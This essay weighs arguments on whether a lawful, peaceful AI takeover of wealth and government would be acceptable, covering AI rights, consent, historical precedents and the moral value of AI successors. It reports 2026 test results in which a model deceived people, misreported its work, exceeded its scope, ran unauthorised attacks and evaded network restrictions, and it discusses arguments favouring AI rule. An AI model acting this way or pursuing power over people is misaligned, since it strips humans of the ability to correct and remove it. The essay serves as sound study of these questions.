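In a July 2024 discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Barnett turned the argument into a thought experiment. Suppose engineers build robots that behave and feel happiness and pain exactly as humans do. The only differences are that they look like robots and are made of silicon instead of carbon. These robots come to own nearly all the world's wealth without breaking any law. Barnett thinks it would be strange to worry about this. He challenges anyone who fears a peaceful takeover by real AI systems to name a morally relevant difference between the two cases.

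Barnett rejects the argument that the robots would never kill us because they are just like us. He thinks a massacre by the robots is very unlikely, but he points out that humans have committed genocide against other humans, so similarity to us would not guarantee our safety. He also rejects the argument that the robots would share our values, because humans disagree deeply with one another too, and most people care especially about themselves and those close to them.

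The reply about genocide doesn't help him much. If even robots just like us might turn on us, we have reason to worry a little about them, but that doesn't make other AI systems any safer.

Many people would also object if 1,000 humans lawfully came to own 99% of the world's wealth. Democracies tax inheritances, break up monopolies and limit campaign donations partly to stop lawful fortunes from turning into political power. If robots outnumbered humans by 99 to one, 99% of the wealth would be an equal share per head, but a thousand robots with the same wealth would be an oligarchy. The thought experiment shows at most that ownership by robots is no worse than ownership by humans.

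Real AI systems also differ from the robots in that anyone with enough computers can copy them in minutes. If a country with 50 million human voters gave AI systems the vote, a company that made 60 million copies of one system would control a majority of the votes. Equal votes work among humans partly because nobody can manufacture voters. This answers Barnett's challenge even if each copy matters as much as a person, although it is a better argument against giving AI systems votes than against letting them own property.

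### What makers owe

Cotton-Barratt, who was debating Barnett, agreed that the robots should be free to grow rich by lawful means, and said the same of various AI systems less like us. He is concerned with what people should do before such systems exist. He imagines a large crèche of babies who, according to an oracle, will have enormous influence over the world. If upbringing affects character, the adults should take more care than usual in raising them, and the babies' future rights don't remove that responsibility.

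This seems right, and it partly avoids the challenge. We can care which AI systems come into existence without finding a flaw in them, because their makers can still choose which ones to build. Barnett said he basically agreed that people should try to shape the future for the better.

They may still disagree about how long to spend on it. In an earlier exchange with Barnett, Emre Kaplan argued that AI will probably change the world irreversibly, so a 2% better chance of an excellent future is worth far more than reaching that future ten years sooner. If we count a mediocre future as worth nothing, the better chance is worth more whenever the excellent future lasts over 500 years (0.02 × 500 = 10). Barnett replied that, by the same reasoning, people should have delayed the industrial revolution. Another reader answered that caution might have been correct at the time, even though things turned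 out well. Kaplan's comparison also leaves out the people who would die during the delay, to whom Barnett gives a lot of weight.

Cotton-Barratt also worries that a nonviolent takeover could still end in catastrophe for humans. After taking power, AI systems might decide that people use too many resources. They might then reduce human rights by legitimate means and cull humans, leaving a small population in something like a nature reserve.

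In the lawful-rise case, an AI majority in parliament could shrink the human population without killing anyone. It could limit each couple to one child, as China did for most families between 1980 and 2015. If every country did this and everyone complied, the population would roughly halve each generation, falling from eight billion to about 250 million after five generations, or roughly 150 years. Each step would be lawful, and humans would never lose all their rights at once.

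### Farmland

One of Barnett's readers asked about a case where AI systems buy farmland and use it for something else. Nobody breaks a law, but after some months or years large numbers of people can't provide for themselves.

Suppose 100 farms feed 1,000 people. The food from each farm sells for $20,000 a year, so each person spends $2,000 on food. AI systems now offer $100,000 a year to rent a farm and cover it with solar panels and computers. Farmers will keep growing food only if it earns them as much, so the cost of feeding one person rises to $10,000. The farm owners get richer, but anyone who has less than $10,000 a year to spend on food goes hungry, unless cheaper food comes from elsewhere.

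Something like this has happened among humans. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), Amartya Sen argued that food was not exceptionally scarce in Bengal in 1943, when a famine killed perhaps 3 million people. Wartime spending had pushed the price of rice far above what rural labourers could pay. Historians still dispute how bad the harvest was, but many who starved had lost any legal claim to food that existed. *Gradual AI Disempowerment* (Eisenpress, 2024) gives the example of the Tecopa pupfish, which became extinct after people who had nothing against it decided that its hot springs were a good place for a resort.

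Barnett answered that mass destitution and death would be bad whether humans or AI systems caused them, but that he doesn't expect them. He thinks automation will create so much wealth that it will be easy to provide for everyone. People could live on dividends, interest, the sale of assets, government welfare, charity, help from relatives, or wages from jobs such as childcare where customers prefer a human.

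He is right about affordability. If the AI economy in the example produces $1 billion a year, a 1% tax raises $10 million, enough to give each of the 1,000 people $10,000. They could then outbid the AI systems for every farm. The payment would have to rise whenever the AI systems' offers did, but a growing economy could pay for that too.

But humans can pass the tax and keep raising it only while they hold a majority in parliament. Once AI officials hold the majority, welfare depends on what those officials decide. Charity depends on the people or AI systems with money to give. Dividends help only those who own shares, and only if courts enforce their ownership. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, the computer scientist David Duvenaud discusses how property rights could erode too.

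Ian Turner raised a similar problem in a discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He asked Barnett what "peacefully and lawfully" would mean once humans had also lost influence over the law and the use of force. He also asked what people would have left to trade, and Barnett replied that they would have the legal right to own property beyond their own labour. But the safety of that property would depend on courts that humans might no longer influence.

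AI systems that owned most of the world's property would have good reason to keep property rights strong, since weak rights would expose them to theft by one another. But owners can protect their own property without protecting everyone's. England had strong property rights in 1800, yet when a woman married, her money and belongings generally became her husband's. Parliament didn't fully change this until 1882.

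### Whose consent?

Barnett sometimes says that humans would transfer power willingly, and sometimes that AI systems would beat them fairly. These claims differ because a takeover could be entirely lawful without anyone's consent. For example, a shopkeeper who loses her customers to a supermarket has lost fairly, but she never agreed to close.

People can agree to every step of a takeover without agreeing to the result. Suppose a million companies each replace their managers with AI systems to keep up with the others. Each owner agreed to the change at their own company, but nobody asked them whether AI systems should run the economy, and all of them might have voted against it.

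A referendum would at least let people vote on a takeover, but it is hard to say who should vote. If one country gives AI systems property rights, they can earn money there and buy land in countries that never agreed to those rights. It also isn't obvious that 51% of voters have the right to permanently give away the political influence of the other 49%.

Voters would also need to understand what they were agreeing to, just as a patient must understand the risks of an operation to properly consent to it. They would have to judge how AI systems would use power decades later, after the systems had been redesigned many times, and much of their information would come from AI systems with an interest in the result.

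The people most affected by an AI takeover might not be alive to vote on it. In 1748, David Hume argued against philosophers who said that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared such people to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Under worldwide AI rule, there might be no other country to move to. Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that every law should expire after 19 years, so that past generations couldn't bind later ones. Hardly any country has done this, but most people accept constitutions older than they are because they can still amend them.

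The ability to withdraw consent may therefore matter more than the original vote. John Stuart Mill held that the law shouldn't enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because that person would be using his freedom to give it up. The same reasoning applies to an electorate that votes to give up all its future votes. On Pettit's view of domination, AI rulers whom nobody could remove would dominate people even if they governed kindly and had won power in a fair election.

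Democratic minorities can't remove their governments either, but they can usually hope to persuade enough people to win the next election. Permanent minorities have no such hope, and some have suffered for it. The Ulster Unionist Party won every election to Northern Ireland's parliament from 1921 to 1972, while Catholics, about a third of the population, faced discrimination in housing and jobs. Under the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, some important decisions need support from both communities. A society of humans and AI systems could have a similar rule, with a human veto over laws on human rights and land. The rule could also protect AI systems from domination by humans, which would matter if AI systems have moral standing. But the veto would have to remain enforceable against the stronger side.

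### Three precedents

In every society, today's rulers will be dead within a century, and people who may reject their values will have replaced them. We don't normally call this a takeover. Barnett says he is happy to let AI systems control some of the future in the same way, even if they don't share his exact values.

Generational succession is a good example for him because it is irreversible and few people object to it. But it replaces people who would have died anyway, and the young will grow old themselves, which gives them a reason to treat the old decently. AI systems would displace living people and the children and grandchildren who would otherwise have succeeded them. The AI systems also wouldn't grow old and depend on human successors.

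Barnett could point to a different kind of precedent, in which elected governments lose power. In July 1945, British voters removed Winston Churchill, who had just led them through the war, and he left office. His party lost about half its seats but stayed in parliament as the opposition and kept its right to campaign, and he became prime minister again in 1951. Losing power in this way does not seriously wrong people, and a takeover would be much easier to accept if it left humans able to oppose those in power and win it back, as Churchill did.

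Germany's Enabling Act of 1933 is the obvious precedent against him. President Hindenburg had lawfully appointed Hitler chancellor in January. After a fire at the parliament building in February, the government suspended civil liberties and began arresting opponents. On 23 March parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let the cabinet make laws without parliament, including ones that departed from the constitution. The 81 Communist members were under arrest or in hiding, as were some of the Social Democrats, and Nazi stormtroopers filled the building. Yet 444 was more than two-thirds of all 647 members, so the Act would have had the required two-thirds majority even if every absent member had voted against it.

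Under the Act, parliament and the president's powers were to remain intact. By mid-July the Nazi Party was the only legal party, and when Hindenburg died the following year, Hitler took over the president's powers. Eisenpress warns that AI systems could similarly gain power through democratic processes and then remove the checks on it.

Lawyers can dispute whether the Enabling Act was legal, given the arrests and threats. Barnett could also say that it wasn't peaceful, and his definition excludes a takeover that subverts the whole political process. But the Act would have been dangerous even if every member had voted freely, because it gave the government the power to abolish the means of removing it. Churchill's opponents took office in 1945 without gaining control over the next election, whereas Hitler's opponents lost both the vote on the Act and their right to organise. A lawful AI rise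 to power resembles 1945 if humans can still campaign, win and have AI officials comply with the result. It resembles 1933 if AI officials can rewrite the rules for their own removal, even if no force is used.

### Would rights keep AI systems peaceful?

People might grant AI systems rights for their own safety, whatever they thought about fairness. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argued that AI systems would have less reason to deceive people if they could pursue their goals openly. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, develop the idea with game theory. They assume that humans and a fairly powerful misaligned AI system can each attack the other or leave it alone, with these illustrative payoffs:

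| | AI system attacks | AI system leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI system 0 |
| **Humans leave it alone** | Humans 0, AI system 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so they fight and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. For humans, attacking mainly means switching the system off or retraining it, which its owner may legally do at any time. Threats of punishment do little to deter the system, because it already expects to lose everything. A treaty wouldn't prevent the fight either, since a side that broke it and won would leave no court to enforce it.

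Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, much as companies have now. An AI system might then design a vaccine in return for computing time. If each such deal is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 deals each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking. But each side should still attack if it expects the other to, so peace is not guaranteed. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant the rights early, while doing so is a large enough sacrifice to show good faith.

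They cite some evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

The model depends on trade lasting a very long time. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance after each deal that trade will end, perhaps because the AI system no longer needs anything from people. The expected value of all future deals is then 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 gained by attacking. For trade to be worth more than attacking with deals of this size, the chance has to be below 0.06%. Salib and Goldstein say that valuing later gains less would generally mean only that more deals were needed, but with a 0.1% chance of trade ending, no number of these deals would be enough. Trade would be worth more if the deals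 grew over time.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails for an AI system so powerful that it could win while losing almost nothing and had nothing to gain from trade. People might also have nothing worth selling, or need energy that the system valued more than their work. They think trade could last longer than most people expect, because even a system that is better at everything may prefer to leave less valuable tasks to humans.

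Lukas Finnveden raised a different problem in reply to Barnett. Companies could make so many copies willing to work for very little that competition would push AI wages down to the cost of running the systems. A system that earned nothing beyond that would have little to lose by rebelling, so the right to earn money might not keep it peaceful. Such low wages would also make a lawful takeover less likely, since humans start with all the wealth.

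Even if trade gave both sides reason to keep the peace, the terms could be unfair to humans. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% of the resources from fighting, so both would accept a peaceful split that gave them more. But if the AI system's chance of winning were 95%, humans could expect only 4% from a war, and they might have to settle for little more than that in peace.

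Rights could also help a moderately powerful system become unbeatable, by letting it buy weapons, influence or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights, conflict with such a system is practically certain, so rights would at worst delay it. That conclusion depends on the payoffs they assume. If good training or security would usually keep such systems peaceful anyway, making them rich adds more risk. Salib and Goldstein would withhold the rights to reproduce, to improve themselves and to keep their activities private, and they suggest banning AI systems from investing in weapons or political influence. Because AI systems would own property, courts could fine them for breaking these rules.

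They take no firm position on political rights. Foreign companies and many immigrants can make contracts and own property in countries where they can't vote, and few governments tax them so heavily that these rights become worthless. AI systems could have a similar status. That would give them much less power than the peaceful takeover Barnett hopes for, in which people hire AI systems to run society. In a 2024 comment on *AI Rights for Human Safety*, he predicted that, in any case, people will probably grant AI systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue, because legal systems have tended to include more and more groups.

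Rights granted to AI systems early might be hard to take back. Salib and Goldstein think this risk is small, because if AI systems did something terrifying, people would unite against them and override their rights. But a lawful takeover may never involve such an event. A safer law might grant the rights for ten years at a time and let only human voters renew them. Even this would protect people only while the vote remained free. The Enabling Act was due to expire after four years, but a parliament made up almost entirely of Nazis renewed it in 1937.

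## Would rule by AI be worse than rule by humans?

People who can't remove their rulers have to live with whatever those rulers want, so a takeover can be bad because of what the new rulers do with their power. It can also be bad because many people die in it, or bad in itself because the new rulers have no right to rule. These problems don't always occur together. An invader who kills a million people might then govern gently for centuries, and a bloodless coup might put a torturer in charge.

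An AI seizure of power and a human coup are about equally bad in themselves, since nearly everyone loses their freedom in both. Which is worse depends mostly on what the rulers would do and how many people would survive.

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He calls this research note rough. He wrote it for Forethought, which also published the work on AI-enabled coups.

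### Are AI systems kinder than people?

Davidson expects the average AI system to meet human moral standards better than the average human does, because of how each gets its character. Evolution favored ancestors who were selfish whenever they could get away with it, and people still often benefit from selfishness. AI developers first train a language model on a huge amount of human writing, much of it unpleasant, but then reward it for answers that seem helpful, harmless and honest. They can also watch an AI system far more closely than parents can watch a child.

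Barnett had formed a similar impression of GPT-4 by April 2024. After dozens of hours of testing, he judged it more ethical and law-abiding than a large fraction of humans, even in strange thought experiments that were probably not in its training data. He accepted that it could be faking but thought this less likely. However, GPT-4 mostly answered questions, whereas today's agents can work alone for hours and have many more chances to break rules.

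Readers on the forum LessWrong, discussing Davidson's note *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, doubted that an AI system's good behaviour shows good values. Training rewards what a system does, not why it does it, so a system that behaved well only until it could seize power would earn the same rewards as a kind one. Another reader described the chatbot Claude as a character that the underlying AI plays, and noted that different instructions bring out different characters. Someone replied that anyone who plays a role in every relevant situation has become that person. That seems right, but nobody has seen how an AI system behaves when it actually has power over everyone, which is the most relevant situation.

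Davidson also worries about his own argument because developers are running out of internet text and may increasingly train AI systems on tasks that a computer marks automatically, such as writing software. This training rewards constant progress and avoiding anything the task doesn't require. An AI ruler with those habits might fill the future with efficient projects of no value to anyone. Davidson suggests training a software agent in a simulated company instead, where it has to deal with colleagues and customers, and where people sometimes check how it treats them.

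### What recent models have done

Evidence from 2026 fits this worry. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope.

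Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model would carry on with a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It had also become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up before finishing. Training that rewards finishing the job could produce both changes, but OpenAI was still investigating the cause.

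The UK's AI Security Institute had tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated computer networks for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests. Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive software developers. In some runs it reasoned that an action was out of bounds but took it anyway, on the grounds that the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

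OpenAI's usual safeguards were off during these tests, and Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. The results still count against assuming that more capable models will be more honest or better at respecting limits. The models broke rules to complete tasks, with no evidence of cruelty, and a ruler that behaved this way would mainly endanger people who got in the way of its tasks.

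They also don't show that AI systems are worse than people, since nobody gave the same tests to a sample of ordinary employees. One of Davidson's readers guessed, based on studies of how models behave in simulated dilemmas, that Claude was more altruistic than the typical Westerner and that most other models were about as altruistic or slightly less so. But the models had no money to lose by being generous.

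Davidson's point about monitoring has some support. On 20 September 2026, another OpenAI model got around network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Few employers would catch a dishonest worker so quickly, but after an AI takeover nobody would be able to stop the training run.

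### What a takeover tells us about the ruler

Even if AI systems are kinder than people on average, the ones that seize power may not be. Davidson accepts that a takeover would be evidence that efforts to align the system had failed. A human takeover would also be evidence that the new ruler was less kind than most people, because most people would never attempt one.

Bayes' rule tells us how much to change our minds. If G means that a potential ruler has good values and T means that it takes over, then

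P(G | T) = P(G) × P(T | G) / [P(G) × P(T | G) + P(not G) × P(T | not G)]

Even if AI systems had good values more often than people do, an AI that seized power could be less likely to have good values than a person who did. As an example with hypothetical numbers, suppose 1,000 AI systems each get a chance to seize power, and 900 have good values. If 1% of the good ones and half of the bad ones take the chance, there are 9 good rulers and 50 bad ones, so an AI ruler has about a 15% chance of being good. Now suppose 1,000 people get the same chance, and 700 have good values. If 1% of the good people and 10% of the bad ones take it, there are 7 good rulers and 30 bad ones, so a human ruler has about a 19% chance of being good.

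Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result:

| Potential rulers | Good before | Good ones who seize power | Bad ones who seize power | Good among those who seize power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 90% | 1% | 50% | 15% |
| AI systems that are kind but not obedient | 90% | 10% | 50% | 64% |
| AI systems if alignment is very hard | 5% | 1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| People | 70% | 1% | 10% | 19% |
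| People, if bad ones are much more ambitious | 70% | 1% | 50% | 4% |

The second row illustrates Davidson's main reason for hope. He thinks that whether an agent seizes power depends less on how good its goals are than on how much it respects the law and other people's freedom. Developers might make a system kind but fail to make it accept correction. It might then take over to, for example, end factory farming. The takeover would still be wrong in itself, but the system might treat people well.

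Some of Davidson's critics expect something closer to the third row. They think that AI systems capable of taking over would almost certainly have bad values, so a takeover would barely change their view of those values. Much of the disagreement with Davidson is therefore about how hard alignment is, which evidence about human tyrants can't settle.

### Cruel rulers and indifferent ones

The table treats all bad rulers alike, but they could be bad in different ways. Davidson expects people who seize power to have more "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, psychopathy and a willingness to manipulate others. Some people enjoy hurting their enemies. An AI system with strange goals would have no particular reason to do that. But many cruel people are cruel because it gets them something, and a dictator with total security and unlimited wealth might have less reason to be cruel.

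Davidson puts a lot of weight on competence. A human ruler might blunder into a disastrous war or make a threat he then has to carry out, but an AI system able to take over the world would probably be too clever to make these mistakes. He notes that a human who followed AI advice could do equally well. Competence also makes a bad ruler harder to remove, so it helps only if the ruler's goals are tolerable.

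An AI takeover seems more likely than a human one to kill everyone. Several readers argued that even terrible people usually want other people to exist, if only to be admired or feared by them. Barnett replied that past conquerors needed human help, and that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with an AI. Barnett also expects that people will find AI companions at least as satisfying as human ones, so a dictator might not miss other people.

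Davidson's point about past conquerors is good, but killing 95% of people is very different from killing everyone. Survivors can have children, and one day they may be free. A human ruler may be the greater danger if we care most about preventing torture, but an AI ruler probably is if we care most about humanity surviving. Davidson's overall conclusion depends on more confidence in alignment than the evidence supports.

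### Would AI lives count?

AI systems might have lives that matter morally too, which could make a future without humans less of a loss. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett develops this argument from total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing. On this view, if an AI system can be happy, its happiness counts as much as a person's. On some versions, satisfying its preferences is good even if it isn't conscious.

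Barnett doesn't think strange goals would change this. He sees nothing more noble in a man's desire for a luxury watch than in an AI system's desire for a paperclip, and either might be happy to get what it wanted. He also argues that human extinction by AI would differ from extinction by an asteroid, because an asteroid would leave no civilisation behind, while AI systems would probably build one.

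He thinks such systems would probably be conscious. Many people believe that both humans and octopuses are conscious, though their last common ancestor was a primitive worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different animals, it may be a common result of complex thought. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a computer could process information the same way. But the octopus is weaker evidence about computers than about animals, because it has nerve cells and a body to protect, and AI systems might solve the same problems in a completely different way.

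We could try to allow for this doubt by giving AI lives less weight. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI systems are conscious, and they would outnumber humans by ten to one. The expected number of conscious beings is then twice as high with AI systems as with humans. But if the systems share a design, they are probably all conscious or all unconscious, so there is also an 80% chance of a universe with no conscious beings. Someone who wants to avoid that outcome could reasonably refuse the gamble.

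Conscious AI systems could also suffer. One of Barnett's readers worried about this happening to AI workers, since fear and stress might help them get work done. Barnett responds to worries about AI cruelty by saying that humans don't set a high standard, given factory farming. That is a fair reason to improve on human values, but it doesn't show that AI values would be better.

Utilitarians might also do better with human rulers. Another reader imagined a million possible sets of values, of which humans hold 1,000, including utilitarianism. An aligned AI that weighted each human view equally would give utilitarianism a weight of one in 1,000, while an AI with values drawn at random from the million would give it one in a million on average. Barnett replied that the next generation of humans might also have different values, and that utilitarianism barely existed 500 years ago. He also expects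 AI values to be far from random, because AI systems learn from human writing. The toy model assumes random values, so it exaggerates the difference. Still, future humans will probably share more of our values than AI systems will.

### When would an AI be a good successor?

*Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* analyses a 2018 essay in which Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AI systems we should be happy to see inherit the universe. He would call an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than take a gamble with a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction 0, a good successor has to be worth at least 90.

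That is a high standard, and Christiano thought most people applied the wrong test for it. In a passage Barnett quotes, Christiano said that comparing AI systems to corporations would be just as accurate as comparing them to children, which is how most people think of them. He imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising something like profit. Barnett answers that such a company might be full of conscious, satisfied minds.

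Christiano had already distinguished an AI that matters morally from one that wants good things. A tyrant's pain matters, for example, but that is no reason to let him rule. Christiano feared that people who rightly cared about AI suffering would come to approve of whatever AI systems chose to do. Companies could make this mistake more likely by designing systems to seem lovable.

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that if we create AI systems that matter morally, it will be extremely hard to keep humanity safe without mistreating them. The safest way to avoid this dilemma would be to not create such systems until we understand them better.

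Christiano thought that some unaligned systems could be good successors. His most plausible candidate was a civilisation that had evolved much as ours did, perhaps inside a vast simulation of Earth. He argued that if we would hope for kindness from aliens in a stronger position than ours, we have some reason to show it to such a civilisation. He admitted that this was an impractical way to build AI. His example shows that a good successor doesn't have to be human, but present AI systems have a very different history from the beings in it.

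Christiano guessed that AI successors might recover about 25% of the value we would lose by failing at alignment, and said further thought might change this to 0% or more than 90%. He was thinking about the rest of the universe, though, and a successor could create great value in distant galaxies after killing everyone on Earth.

### What we owe to people already alive

Living people would still have moral claims even if their AI successors were excellent. If a hospital killed a healthy patient to free a room for two happier people, their happiness would not excuse the killing. Similarly, creating an AI civilisation with a trillion happy members would not justify killing eight billion humans.

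Barnett agrees that it would be terrible if everyone died, but he thinks it would not be far worse than billions of people dying of old age over several decades, as already happens. This seems to understate the difference. A child who dies in a takeover loses far more years than someone who dies at 85, and people generally have a stronger claim not to be killed than to be saved from ageing.

He also argues that living people could gain enough from AI to justify a serious risk. He cites a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which people might accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for very rapid growth. That figure assumes that each doubling of consumption adds the same benefit, however rich people already are. In a more cautious version, the benefit is a constant minus 1/c, where c is consumption. Doubling c from 1 to 2 then adds 0.5, but even infinite consumption would add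 only another 0.5, so people would accept much less risk. If AI also lengthened lives, the answer would change again, because people can compare longer lives directly with the lives they put at risk.

The gamble is attractive only if ordinary people receive the wealth and medicine, and neither a human dictator nor an AI ruler would have to share them.

### Is it wrong to prefer humans?

Some people want humanity to survive even if its successors would be just as happy. Barnett calls this "human species preservationism" and rejects it as speciesist, meaning that it favours some beings merely because of their species. As he describes it, the view would justify delaying a cure for ageing by 100 years to make human extinction one percentage point less likely, even though billions of people would die because of the delay.

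The philosopher Bernard Williams defended something like this preference in *The Human Prejudice*. He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. Williams thought a human who agreed to help them would have misunderstood something important, and that the natural question to ask that person would be "Which side are you on?" Peter Singer, who popularized the word "speciesism", answered that people ask the same question in wars and racial conflicts to silence anyone who doubts their side is right.

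Singer's reply works against the claim that human suffering matters more than equal suffering in others, but it works less well against more modest kinds of partiality. A mother may save her own child from a fire before a stranger's without thinking that the stranger's child matters less, though this doesn't entitle her to burn down a neighbour's house to keep her own child warm. Similarly, humans could be entitled to decline to create their replacements, and to defend themselves against a takeover, without being entitled to torture AI systems that already exist. People can also value things that would end with us, such as languages, families and traditions.

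Our descendants may abandon all of these too, but people usually pass their traditions on to children, who then decide what to change. Someone can prefer that process to a sudden replacement without believing that human DNA is special.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

A lasting transfer of power would be dangerous even if we were fairly confident in the new rulers. If people had fixed their values forever 200 years ago, they might have kept slavery. Christiano thought that even if we knew how to build an AI that would probably be a good successor, we should strongly prefer aligned AI, because it would leave us time to think before doing anything irreversible. We could still give AI systems the galaxies later if we decided they deserved them.

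Barnett objects that this treats human judgement as special. But the argument assumes only that humans might learn something and could act on it, not that they are wiser than AI systems.

Human rule preserves this chance only if the rulers can be replaced. In the past, dictators have grown old, quarrelled with their generals and died. If survivors had a 1% chance each year of regaining their freedom, they would have about a 63% chance within a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A dictator with obedient AI soldiers might have no generals to fear, and if medicine stopped him from ageing, the yearly chance could fall almost to zero. The human coup would then be nearly as hard to reverse as an AI seizure of power that left people alive.
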